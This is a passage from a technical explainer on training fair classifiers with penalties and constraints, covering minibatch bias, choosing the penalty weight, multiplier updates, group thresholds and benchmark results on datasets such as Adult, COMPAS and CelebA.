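Many builders keep a biased penalty and make the bias small. Suppose the true gap is zero, 40% of people are accepted, and group B makes up 5% of the records. The squared gap in a batch is then too high by these amounts:

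| Batch | People from B | Extra squared gap | Equivalent real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 at random | about 3 | 0.084 | 0.29 |
| 64, half from each group | 32 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 at random | about 51 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 1,024, half from each group | 512 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

About 4% of the random batches of 64 contain nobody from B, so the gap can't be estimated from them. Balanced batches solve that problem, but they over-represent B in the average loss. To restore the original mix, the builder has to multiply each loss in A by 1.9 and each loss in B by 0.1.

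Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) use ordinary minibatches in *fairret*, a library of fairness penalties for neural networks, but warn that small ones give poor estimates of the groups' rates. *FairGrad* (2022) reweights people during training according to the fairness it measures on each batch. On the CelebA photographs, it gave fair linear models at every batch size tested, but the paper still recommends larger batches because fairness varied slightly less with them.

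Changing the mix of groups in the batches can also reduce unfairness. *FairBatch* (2020) adjusts each group's share of the batches during training, with no penalty in the loss. On COMPAS, this cut the equal opportunity gap from 0.239 to 0.022 and left accuracy unchanged at 68.1%. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.054 to 0.011 and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.4%.

A running average pools the group rates from recent batches. Averaging over 50 batches of 64 uses data from 3,200 people, which removes most of the noise but mixes in rates from older versions of the model. Updating the model in small steps keeps the error from these older rates low. FERMI's W is a running average of this kind, and FERMI also has a convergence proof.

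### A benchmark for neural networks

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, tested methods that limit unfairness instead of penalising it. They found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for their setting, in which both the loss and the limit are noisy and the network is neither convex nor smooth. They did not test FERMI, and its theorem doesn't cover this setting because it applies to a penalty and assumes a smooth model.

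The task was to predict incomes above 50,000 dollars for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, with race (white or non-white) as the sensitive attribute. The limit applied to the difference between the groups' average losses, which could be at most 0.005. The algorithms enforce it in different ways:

- *Stochastic Ghost* solves a small optimisation problem at each step, combining batches of random size so that the resulting direction is unbiased.
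- The *augmented Lagrangian* method raises a multiplier while the model exceeds the limit and adds a squared penalty. To avoid the usual bias from squaring, it estimates the excess and its slope from independent samples. *SSL-ALM* is a smoothed version.
- *Switching Subgradient* lowers the loss while the batch satisfies the limit and otherwise works on the limit.

The table shows averages over ten runs on test data. The independence column gives the average distance of the groups' acceptance rates from their mean, and the separation column gives the same measure computed within each true label.

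| Method | Error | Independence | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| fairret penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Switching Subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 |

Kliachkin and colleagues judge the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. The plain version's error rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training, which is more than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of at most two points). SSL-ALM's error rate was only 1.4 points higher, which is within that variation.

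Switching Subgradient kept best to the limit on the difference in average loss between groups, but its decisions were slightly less fair than those of ordinary training. Its predictions were bunched in the middle of the range. When every predicted probability is close to one half, both groups have nearly the same average loss, even if everyone in one group is just above the cut-off and everyone in the other is just below it. Limiting differences in loss is therefore a poor substitute for limiting differences in decisions, however well the algorithm handles small batches.

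The fairret penalty was very sensitive to its weight. The validation loss was 0.421 at a weight of 2, 0.539 at 3 and 0.676 at 4, the last of which is close to the 0.693 from assigning everyone a probability of one half. Across 12 settings of the augmented Lagrangian methods, the loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46. In a second experiment, on Virginia data with marital status as a five-valued attribute, a simple penalty on loss differences performed about as well as the constrained methods, but only after a preliminary search for a suitable λ.

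## Choosing the penalty weight

In the Oklahoma benchmark, the fairret penalty produced a sound model at a weight of 2 and a nearly useless one at 4. A real lender has no formula for finding the right weight in advance, so developers train models with many different penalty weights and compare them.

### A tuning procedure

The builder first splits the records into training records, validation records for choosing between models, and test records for the final measurement. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, split eight credit datasets 70/10/20. The rest of the procedure has six steps:

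1. Tune the model without a penalty, so that later comparisons start from a good baseline.
2. Train with λ = 0 and with weights spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and so on up to 10. Repeat each weight with several random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the batches.
3. On the validation records, average the results over the seeds and plot accuracy against the fairness measure that matters, such as the parity gap at the lender's actual cut-off. The penalty itself is no substitute, since it can vanish while decisions stay unequal.
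4. Discard every model that another model beats on one of the two measures and at least equals on the other. Such a model is called dominated.
5. Choose among the rest by a rule fixed before anyone saw the plot.
6. Measure the chosen model once on the test records, and report the result whatever it is.

Averaging over seeds guards against picking a run that did well by chance. Suppose 40 models have the same true gap, and each is measured with a random error of standard deviation 0.02. The lowest measured gap will be about 0.043 too low on average. Measuring the chosen model's gap again on the test records removes this bias only if the builder hasn't used those records to choose the model.

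### How the rule changes the choice

The figures in this table are invented. They represent validation results, averaged over five seeds, for a lender whose applicants repay 76% of the time.

| λ | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 0.180 |
| 0.03 | 84.7% | 0.145 |
| 0.1 | 84.0% | 0.090 |
| 0.3 | 82.5% | 0.045 |
| 1 | 79.0% | 0.020 |
| 3 | 78.5% | 0.030 |
| 10 | 76.0% | 0 |

The model at λ = 3 can be ruled out because the one at λ = 1 is better on both measures. Lohaus and colleagues tried two rules that could help choose among the rest. The first selects the fairest model whose accuracy is at least 90% of the highest accuracy. The threshold here is 76.5%, so the rule selects λ = 1. The second selects the most accurate model with a gap below 0.05, which is the one at λ = 0.3.

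In Lohaus and colleagues' experiments the two rules gave very similar results, but the accuracy floor is risky when one label is common. With a floor of 89% instead of 90%, the rule would pick λ = 10, where the model accepts everyone. A limit on the gap is the better default, provided the builder also requires the model to be clearly more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

### Stating a target instead of a weight

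As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a penalty weight only sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss, and the two may be in different units. Even with the same penalty and loss, the effect of a weight depends on the data, so one cannot tell how fair a model is from a weight of 0.3 alone.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on all eight of their credit datasets, with age as the sensitive attribute, and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 changed the AUC by at most 0.005 on six datasets and lowered it by 0.023 on a seventh. On the eighth, a set of 233,154 vehicle loans, the AUC fell from 0.638 to 0.500, which is no better than guessing. The AUC of logistic regression on the same loans fell only from 0.631 to 0.595.

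A usable target names the measure, the groups, the cut-off and the permitted difference. For example, the acceptance rates of men and women at a cut-off of 0.5 should differ by no more than 0.05. The target means the same thing even if the builder changes the model or the loss. Ramirez and colleagues add that a stated limit helps accountability, because anyone can check whether a model meets it and loosening it is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight can be mistaken for routine tuning.

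In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view that a penalty sets a deliberate exchange rate between accuracy and fairness, which suits some applications better than a maximum level of unfairness. Ramirez and colleagues also accept penalties where fairness is a preference and not a requirement. But the exchange rate needs to be in units people can understand, such as one point of accuracy for three points of the parity gap, and the raw λ of a surrogate penalty rarely is.

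### Searching for the weight that meets a target

Given a target, the builder can search for λ instead of trying a whole grid. SearchFair, a method by Lohaus and colleagues, uses a signed penalty, so that a small λ leaves one group ahead and a large λ puts the other ahead. It repeatedly halves the interval between these two weights, keeping the half in which the gap changes sign.

In the earlier example with uniform scores, the gap under a signed penalty is 0.25 − 2.5λ over most of the range. Starting from the interval between 0 and 1, the search tries λ values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.094, 0.109 and 0.102. The last value leaves a gap of −0.004. SearchFair takes ten such steps and trains a model at each one.

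The search can fail if the gap jumps over zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove that it changes continuously with λ if the penalty is convex and bounded, the objective as a whole is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere), and almost nobody's score lies exactly on the cut-off. The main step bounds how far the model f can move when λ changes:

$$\|f_\lambda-f_{\lambda'}\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{8B}{m}\,|\lambda-\lambda'|}$$

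Here B is the largest size of the penalty and m is the minimum curvature, which ordinary regularisation of the model's weights can supply. A small change in λ therefore moves the model only slightly, which changes few decisions if few people are on the boundary. If the gap is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere between them. The same argument works for any target between the two gaps.

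The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose training objectives aren't strongly convex. It also applies to the gap in the population, not the gap in a sample, which changes in small jumps as individual decisions flip. Finally, it doesn't guarantee a useful model. On Communities and Crime, SearchFair with a linear model cut the parity gap from 0.65 to 0.01, but the error rate rose from 16% to 33%, close to the 34% of a constant prediction. On Dutch census data, it cut the gap from 0.17 to 0.02 while the error rate rose from 19% to 23%, still far below the 48% of a constant prediction.

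### Updating the weight during training

A search repeats the whole training run at every step. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, where the requirement was that half of a network's weights be zero, bisection took seven runs. The alternative is to adjust λ while the model trains. After each update of the model, the program sets

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(\text{gap}-\varepsilon)\big)$$

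where ε is the permitted gap and η_λ a step size. With ε = 0.05, a current gap of 0.20 and a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.015. It keeps rising while the gap is too large and falls once the gap is below the limit. A weight that behaves this way is a Lagrange multiplier, and a fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size is zero.

The step size still needs tuning, but a poor choice affects how well training goes, not which problem it solves. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrated this on a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. None of the fixed weights they tried produced an average of 70%, but the multiplier did for step sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. It also solved their cosine example, which no fixed weight can solve, but only with an update that reacts to changes in the violation as well as its size. The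 plain update tends to overshoot because λ keeps rising until the violation reaches zero.

Updating λ requires the value of the gap but not its gradient, so the update can use the gap in the model's actual decisions, while the model is still trained on a smooth surrogate. The gap should be measured on a large sample or as a running average, because small batches exaggerate it and would raise λ unnecessarily.

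### Reducing the problem to weighted classification

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) also treats the penalty weights as multipliers, but its method works with any learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each record. When the multipliers are fixed, each person has one loss if accepted and another if refused, so training becomes ordinary classification with weighted records.

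If two groups are the same size, group A has the higher acceptance rate, and λ = 0.1 on the signed gap, then accepting a member of A adds a penalty of λ/0.5 = 0.2 mistakes, and accepting a member of B subtracts 0.2. The program therefore gives a weight of 0.8 to good payers in A and defaulters in B, and 1.2 to defaulters in A and good payers in B. If λ exceeds 0.5, the penalty for accepting a good payer from A is larger than the one mistake it avoids, so the program changes that person's training label to "refuse".

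The full method is a repeated game. One player trains the best classifier for the current multipliers. The other raises the multipliers of the violated limits, with an upper bound B on their total:

$$\lambda_k=B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}},\qquad \theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k+\eta\,(\text{violation of limit }k)$$

The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The result is the collection of classifiers trained along the way, and the lender draws one at random for each decision. If the learning algorithm finds the best weighted classifier, this mixture has nearly the lowest training error of any mixture within the limits. Mixing also allows trade-offs that no single model offers, but two identical applicants can get different decisions. A second version tries a grid of multipliers and keeps one deterministic classifier. According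 to *FIFA* (2022), this is practical when there are few limits, for instance because there are few sensitive attributes.

### One weight for each group

A single penalty weight may be too strong for one group and too weak for another, but trying every combination of eight values for each of three groups would need 512 training runs. Nakamoto and colleagues instead draw the weights at random on a logarithmic scale and keep the set that scores best in five-fold cross-validation, which trains the model on four fifths of the records, scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been used for scoring.

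Their data cover 67,901 American patients with chronic kidney disease, 2,817 of whom developed kidney failure in 2019. Unfairness is the shortfall in a group's true positive rate compared with white patients. The selection rule minimises

$$\alpha\,\frac{U}{U_0}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_0-A}{A_0-0.5}$$

where U is unfairness, A is accuracy, the subscript 0 marks the unpenalised model, and the builder chooses α between 0 and 1. U can average the groups' shortfalls in proportion to their size, average them equally, or take the largest. The table includes two versions of Agarwal and colleagues' method for comparison, and gives the shortfalls in percentage points.

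| Model | Accuracy | Kidney failures found | Black | Asian | Hispanic non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Groups weighted by size, any α tried | 95% | 39% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Groups weighted equally, α up to 0.6 | 95% | 32% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Groups weighted equally, α from 0.7 | 90% | 31% | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Reductions, random mixture, tolerance 0.1 | 96% | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
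| Reductions, grid | 40% | 83% | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Weighting groups by size removed the shortfall in true positive rate for Black and Hispanic patients with no visible loss of accuracy, but left most of it for Asian patients, who are 2% of the sample. Equal weighting nearly closed the Asian shortfall, but the model then missed more cases overall. The figures for Asian patients are uncertain because only about 100 of them developed kidney failure, which gives their true positive rate a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points.

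The selection rule is also flawed because its score leaves out how many cases a model finds. Only 4% of patients developed kidney failure, so a model that flagged nobody would be 96% accurate and perfectly equal, and would score better than any of the penalised models. On the published figures, the random mixture would also beat them, but Nakamoto and colleagues reject it because it finds too few cases.

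The same thing happens in the invented table, where the rule with α = ½ picks the model that accepts everyone. Replacing the 0.5 in the formula with 0.76, the accuracy of a constant answer, changes the choice to λ = 0.3.

### Changing the trade-off after training

A lender's target may change after the model is in use, and retraining a large network for each new target takes a lot of computation. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) compares ways to avoid retraining. One method, YOTO ("you only train once"), gives λ to the network as an input. Each training step uses a new λ, drawn between 10⁻⁶ and 10 on a logarithmic scale, and a binary search on the same scale later finds the value that meets the target. Another method, FairBayes, trains an ordinary model and then shifts the decision threshold for each group.

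Sakata and Fukuchi's own method, GFB, also shifts group thresholds, but it first trains the network to move scores towards the thresholds that give exact parity, so that relaxing the target slightly recovers as much accuracy as possible. On the CelebA photographs, training took about 50 minutes and each change of target took about 0.05 seconds. EPO, which retrains for every target, took 76 minutes each time.

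Sakata and Fukuchi compare whole trade-off curves by *hypervolume*. They rescale accuracy and the gap to run from 0 to 1, and draw a rectangle from each model's point to the worst corner, where accuracy is 0 and the gap is 1. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. For example, a model with accuracy 0.9 and gap 0.6 covers 0.36, and one with accuracy 0.5 and gap 0.1 covers 0.45. The two rectangles overlap by 0.20, so the hypervolume is 0.61.

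A bad third model, with accuracy 0.4 and gap 0.8, would add nothing to this total. *Inverted hypervolume* accounts for such models by extending the rectangles to the best corner instead, so lower values are better. The first two models score 0.10, and adding the third raises the score to 0.48.

The table gives hypervolume, then inverted hypervolume, averaged over five runs. FairBiNN is another method that needs retraining for each target.

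| Data | GFB | FairBayes | YOTO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.82 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.69 / 0.38 |
| UTKFace | 0.86 / 0.10 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.16 | 0.89 / 0.26 |
| Adult | 0.80 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.43 | 0.76 / 0.35 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 / 0.14 | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.64 / 0.37 | 0.84 / 0.22 |

GFB never scored worst on either measure, and on Adult the much simpler FairBayes did about as well. The comparison somewhat favours these two methods, because Sakata and Fukuchi selected training checkpoints for them by hypervolume but for YOTO by validation loss. Hypervolume also depends on the rescaling, which used the extremes among the methods compared, so the values can't be compared with those in other papers. Hypervolume can help a builder choose a method, but a lender deploys the model at one point on the curve, and a higher hypervolume doesn't guarantee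 a better model at that point.

### Building the limit into the network

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, train a network without a penalty weight. They add a final layer that replaces each batch of predictions with the nearest batch that meets the fairness limit, and they train the network through this layer. Suppose group A's average prediction exceeds group B's by d, and the limit on this difference is ε, which is smaller than d. The layer then lowers every prediction in A by (d − ε) times B's share of the batch and raises every prediction in B by (d − ε) times A's share. With 90 people from A, 10 from B, a difference of 0.20 and a limit of 0.01, predictions in A fall by 0.019 and those in B rise by 0.171.

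One person's prediction therefore depends on who else is in the batch, and the layer needs everyone's group as input. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues instead carry a multiplier from one batch to the next, which controls the average violation over time. The guarantee covers only average predictions, so acceptance rates can still differ between groups.

In one test, a network predicted the wages of 1,200 employees under ten constraints. Each of five attributes, such as sex and age, split the employees into two groups, and the network's average error had to be almost exactly zero in every group.

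| Method | Limits met | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |
| Adjustment after training | 10 of 10 | 0.0838 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |

In smile detection on CelebA, networks with the layer were 81% to 92% accurate. Penalised networks were 50% accurate, although cross-validation had picked the smallest λ that met the limit. In a third test, on 32 artificial datasets, penalised models chosen on validation data exceeded the limit 11 times with large batches, and in four of those the gap was more than 15 times the target.

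These tests used very tight limits, such as a difference of 0.001 in average scores on CelebA, and a smooth penalty is weakest at such limits. The results are a good reason not to use a penalty for near-exact parity, but they are weaker evidence about a limit of 0.05. The layer's advantage over adjusting a finished model was typically 2% to 5% in accuracy on the images, much smaller than its advantage over penalties.

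### Separating a bad weight from a bad model

A poor trade-off curve may come from the fairness criterion, the model or the training. Medina-Olivares and colleagues distinguish these causes with a reference frontier for credit scores. They measure unfairness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. They compute this distance separately for people who defaulted and people who repaid, then add the two.

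To draw the frontier, they take an estimate r of each validation applicant's risk, usually from an unpenalised model, and look for the scores s that minimise

$$\text{expected log loss of }s\text{ under }r\;+\;\xi\times\text{unfairness of }s$$

for many values of ξ. No model restricts the scores, so the program can set each applicant's score freely. The vertical distance from a trained model to this frontier is the loss that a better model or better training might recover at the same level of fairness. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of 150,000 applicants, neural networks stayed closer to the frontier than logistic regression did. A builder with that result should change the model before spending more time on λ.

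The frontier is only a benchmark, because its unfairness is computed from the applicants' actual outcomes, which are not available when a model makes its predictions, and because any errors in r affect it. It is also noisy on small datasets. South German Credit has 1,000 applicants, so a 10% validation set contains about 19 people aged 25 or under, of whom perhaps six defaulted.

### Signs of a bad choice

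The most common failure is a model that makes constant predictions. A table of gaps doesn't reveal this failure, because the model gives every group the same predictions. The builder can detect it by checking the overall acceptance rate, the spread of the scores and the AUC, and by comparing the model's accuracy with that of always predicting the more common label. The naive baseline replaces randomly chosen predictions with that label. If the penalised model's trade-off curve is no better than the baseline's, the penalty has no benefit.

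A curve can also fold back, so that a larger λ widens the gap, as between λ = 1 and λ = 3 in the invented table. A signed penalty may have overshot parity, λ may have passed the largest value for which the objective has a minimum, the surrogate may no longer track the real gap, or training may have failed to converge. Plotting the signed gap and the penalty against λ usually shows which of these happened. Noise in the selection can look similar, as in the kidney study, where raising α from 0.6 to 0.7 under equal weighting increased the largest shortfall from 4 points to 6.

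If results at one weight vary more between seeds than between neighbouring weights, they don't justify a fine choice of λ. For example, EPO's inverted hypervolume on the UTKFace photographs averaged 0.44 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. More seeds give a more precise average, but the lender will deploy a single model and should check that model's gap. Stability alone is weak evidence that a model works, since the neural network that collapsed on the vehicle loans had an AUC of 0.500 with a standard deviation of zero over ten seeds.

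## How much accuracy fairness costs on real data

How much accuracy a penalised model loses depends on the data, the fairness criterion and how good the model it replaces was. Results reported so far include accuracy falling by 1.5 to 2 percentage points on Adult and squared error doubling for some continuous attributes. Most newer measurements on the standard datasets show losses of two points or less, but some of them are weaker evidence than they look.

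### Recent measurements

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, trained a penalised logistic regression without access to the sensitive attribute. They estimated each person's group from related features, such as age and marital status in the Adult dataset, and penalised the correlation between the predictions and the estimated group. For comparison, they report a constrained model that had the recorded attribute. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five random splits of the data.

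| Data | Training | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.681 ± 0.004 | 0.242 ± 0.021 | 0.171 ± 0.015 |
| COMPAS | Constraint, recorded race | 0.674 ± 0.002 | 0.154 ± 0.032 | 0.122 ± 0.031 |
| COMPAS | Penalty, estimated race, λ = 0.3 | 0.678 ± 0.010 | 0.130 ± 0.017 | 0.132 ± 0.008 |
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.856 ± 0.001 | 0.046 ± 0.006 | 0.089 ± 0.005 |
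| Adult | Constraint, recorded sex | 0.845 ± 0.002 | 0.040 ± 0.004 | 0.058 ± 0.003 |
| Adult | Penalty, estimated sex, λ = 0.3 | 0.837 ± 0.039 | 0.025 ± 0.007 | 0.058 ± 0.002 |

On COMPAS the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.003, or about 11 more misclassified defendants in each test set of 3,525. This drop is well within the variation between splits. On Adult accuracy fell by 0.019, but the standard deviation was 0.039, so the model did much worse on some splits than on others.

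The parity gaps are harder to compare. For their own method, Lin and Booth report the gap between estimated groups, and the estimates are poor. The estimates had an AUC of 0.62 on COMPAS and 0.70 on Adult, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, so the gap between the real groups could be larger than the one in the table. The results for models trained with the recorded attribute are more reliable. Those models closed about a third of the parity gap and lost 0.7 points of accuracy on COMPAS and 1.1 on Adult.

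Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, plotted whole trade-off curves for a small neural network on four datasets. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' average predicted probabilities, in eight versions that differ in whom they compare. On Adult, accuracy started at 84.9% and the ratio started just below 0.5. Accuracy hardly changed at low λ and fell faster at higher λ, as the theory predicts. On MEPS, an American health survey used to predict who will make ten or more medical visits in a year, accuracy rose slightly at first. On German Credit, which has 1,000 records, the curves were erratic.

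In their COMPAS result, the penalty lowers accuracy only from 96.6% to 96.1%, with a ratio of 0.95. However, other researchers reach only 67% or 68% when they predict reoffending from these records. An input column probably revealed the outcome, for example by recording something that happened after the new offence. If so, we can't infer from this small loss how much fairness would reduce accuracy when the outcome is unknown.

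Zhang and colleagues tested their rule for more than two outcomes on Adult and on three tasks with at least four classes. Enforcing fairness usually lowered accuracy. On Adult, however, accuracy rose under equalised odds for some methods, mainly those that act during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to removing bias that had been making the model less accurate.

A fairness constraint can't raise the accuracy of the best possible rule, as long as the labels and the population stay the same. If adding the penalty raises accuracy on test records, the ordinary model must have fallen short of that rule, perhaps because it overfitted or stopped training too early. The penalty then helps as ordinary regularisation does, and better tuning of the ordinary model might have produced the same gain. The adversarial experiment on the same data with the same criterion lost accuracy, so a gain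 can't be relied on.

### Which penalty loses the least

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, compared penalty methods in 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets, using the same code and data preparation throughout. The methods included a smoothed parity gap, the prejudice remover, HSIC, adversarial debiasing, and LAFTR, which applies an adversary to a hidden layer. To pool results across datasets, they divided each model's accuracy and unfairness by those of an ordinary model.

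HSIC had the best overall trade-off, especially on tabular data, but did less well on images. A larger penalty weight generally led to a smaller gap, except with adversarial debiasing, where the results were scattered. Han and colleagues trained the adversary by gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the predictor. They chose this version for its stability. It omits the projection that made training less stable in other experiments.

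In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran the benchmark's code on seven tabular datasets and varied the batch size, the learning rate and the network. On Adult, HSIC did best under the original settings, but the smoothed gap and the prejudice remover matched or beat it under others. With large batches and a high learning rate, most methods failed to converge, but adversarial debiasing and LAFTR still gave good fairness scores.

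HSIC also lost its lead on COMPAS and German Credit. These datasets are small, so the benchmark trained on them in small batches. HSIC compares pairs of people within a batch, and a batch of 32 has only 496 pairs, compared with more than half a million in a batch of 1,024. The pooled results hid this weakness because most of the datasets were large.

When Ganesh and colleagues kept only each method's best runs, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and on German Credit all seven were. The best runs include lucky ones, so some of this agreement is noise. Still, tuning appears to matter more than the choice between the leading penalties, and a builder can choose on other grounds:

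| Method | Training time, Adult | Training time, ACSIncome | Adult predictions that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 min 40 s | 7 min 10 s | 17% |
| Smoothed parity gap | 1 min 40 s | 7 min 10 s | 30% |
| HSIC | 2 min | 9 min 50 s | 28% |
| LAFTR | 1 min 50 s | 9 min 30 s | 32% |
| Prejudice remover | 2 min | 10 min | 34% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 1 min 40 s | 7 min 50 s | 47% |

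The last column gives the share of people whose prediction differs between models of similar accuracy. Every penalty raised this share, and adversarial debiasing raised it to almost half. The smoothed gap adds no measurable training time and is among the most accurate methods on Adult, so it is a reasonable first choice when there are two groups and the goal is demographic parity.

### Thresholds on the most accurate model

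All of these methods may be more complicated than necessary. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared fair training with the older method of taking an accurate model and choosing a separate threshold for each group. They found two mistakes in earlier comparisons that had made the older method look worse than it is.

One mistake is to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Researchers have usually set thresholds for exact equality and compared them with trained models that only came close to it. In the earlier example with uniform scores, exact parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 points and closing half the gap lowers it by 0.31. Someone who compared thresholds at exact parity with a penalised model that closed half the gap would credit the penalty with a 0.94-point accuracy advantage that came entirely from the looser target. Cruz and Hardt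 therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

The other mistake is to start from different underlying models. If one researcher adds a penalty to a strong network and another adjusts thresholds on a weak regression, comparing their results mostly measures the difference between the network and the regression.

#### Undoing the constraint

To remove that difference, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained to be fair and choose a new threshold for each group based on accuracy alone. This step, which they call *unprocessing*, shows how accurate the model's scores would be without a fairness requirement.

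Suppose a penalty in the uniform example makes a model subtract 0.1 from the repayment probability of everyone in group A and add 0.1 for everyone in group B. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model achieves parity at 70% accuracy. Unprocessing moves the cut-off to 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, which restores the original decisions, with 71.25% accuracy and a gap of 25 points. The penalty had therefore shifted the scores without losing any information. If unprocessing had recovered only 70.5% accuracy, the scores would have been worse than an ordinary model's, and applying thresholds to the ordinary model would probably be the better way to reach parity.

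#### The experiment

The main experiment used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, each with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records and four racial groups. The fairness criterion was equalised odds, with unfairness measured as the largest gap between any two groups in true or false positive rates. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models with randomly chosen settings, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They unprocessed all the models on validation data, picked the one with the highest accuracy, and computed its best thresholds for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.

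On test data, the curve from this single model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of unfairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The result also held with only two racial groups and on a separate medical survey. The study covers about 11,000 models. Choosing thresholds also takes little computation, whereas the main version of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

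The winning model was always a form of gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. For income and health insurance coverage, it came from ordinary training. For the other three tasks, it came from a fairness method whose constraint Cruz and Hardt had then undone. Fair training helped on those three tasks by producing better scores, which can then be thresholded to reach any level of fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the scores may have improved because some fairness methods use far more computation.

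Cruz and Hardt also did not test a dependence penalty of the kind described here. They tested two fairness methods that change the data, two versions of the reductions method, and a constrained form of gradient boosting. The case against penalties rests on the theorem by Hardt and colleagues that thresholds on nearly optimal scores are nearly optimal under equalised odds. Gradient boosting probably produces nearly optimal scores on large tables of survey answers. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where thresholds may do less well, as Sakata and Fukuchi's results on CelebA suggest.

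### When nobody knows the attribute at decision time

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group and to be allowed to use it. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, offer a correction for lenders who can't meet these conditions. They leave the finished model alone and train a second, usually smaller, model T that adds a correction to its score:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x)=f_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)$$

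T uses only the ordinary features, so S is needed only during training. One part of T's training objective keeps the corrected scores close to the originals, and the other is λ times any dependence penalty.

For linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the same model as training with the penalty from the start. For these models the average loss has the form L(θ) = F(θ) − θᵀG, where F is convex and G is a fixed summary of the records. Let θ₀ be the weights after ordinary training. L has zero slope at θ₀, so the slope of F there equals G. The measure of closeness is the Bregman divergence, the height of F above its tangent line at θ₀:

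$$F(\theta)-F(\theta_0)-G^\top(\theta-\theta_0)=L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)$$

The distance from the finished model therefore equals the ordinary loss minus a constant. Adding the same penalty to both gives two objectives that the same model minimises for every λ, so the two methods have identical trade-off curves. In linear regression, for instance, the average squared difference between the old and new predictions equals the increase in average squared error on the training data.

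The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the curves were again similar in experiments on Adult, COMPAS and several other datasets. Ţifrea and colleagues tried three penalties, including the density-based one by Mary and others for continuous attributes. The correction did better than full training when few records included the sensitive attribute, because every record can be used to keep the scores close to the originals, even if its label and group membership are missing.

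The lender still loses more accuracy than it would if its decisions could use the sensitive attribute. But with this method it doesn't have to retrain the main model, and the dependence penalty is useful here because Cruz and Hardt's thresholds are unavailable.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two methods together. On two tasks with several classes, they trained attribute-blind models until the equalised odds gap fell below a chosen level, then corrected the outputs to reduce the gap further. The results were mostly between those of the two methods used separately.

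### How benchmarks distort the cost

Across the papers that Han and colleagues collected, the reported accuracy of models differs by up to 0.17 on Adult and 0.09 on German Credit. These differences are several times larger than the accuracy usually lost by making a model fairer. They come partly from how researchers clean and split the data, so we can learn little about the methods by comparing a loss of one point in one paper with a loss of two in another.

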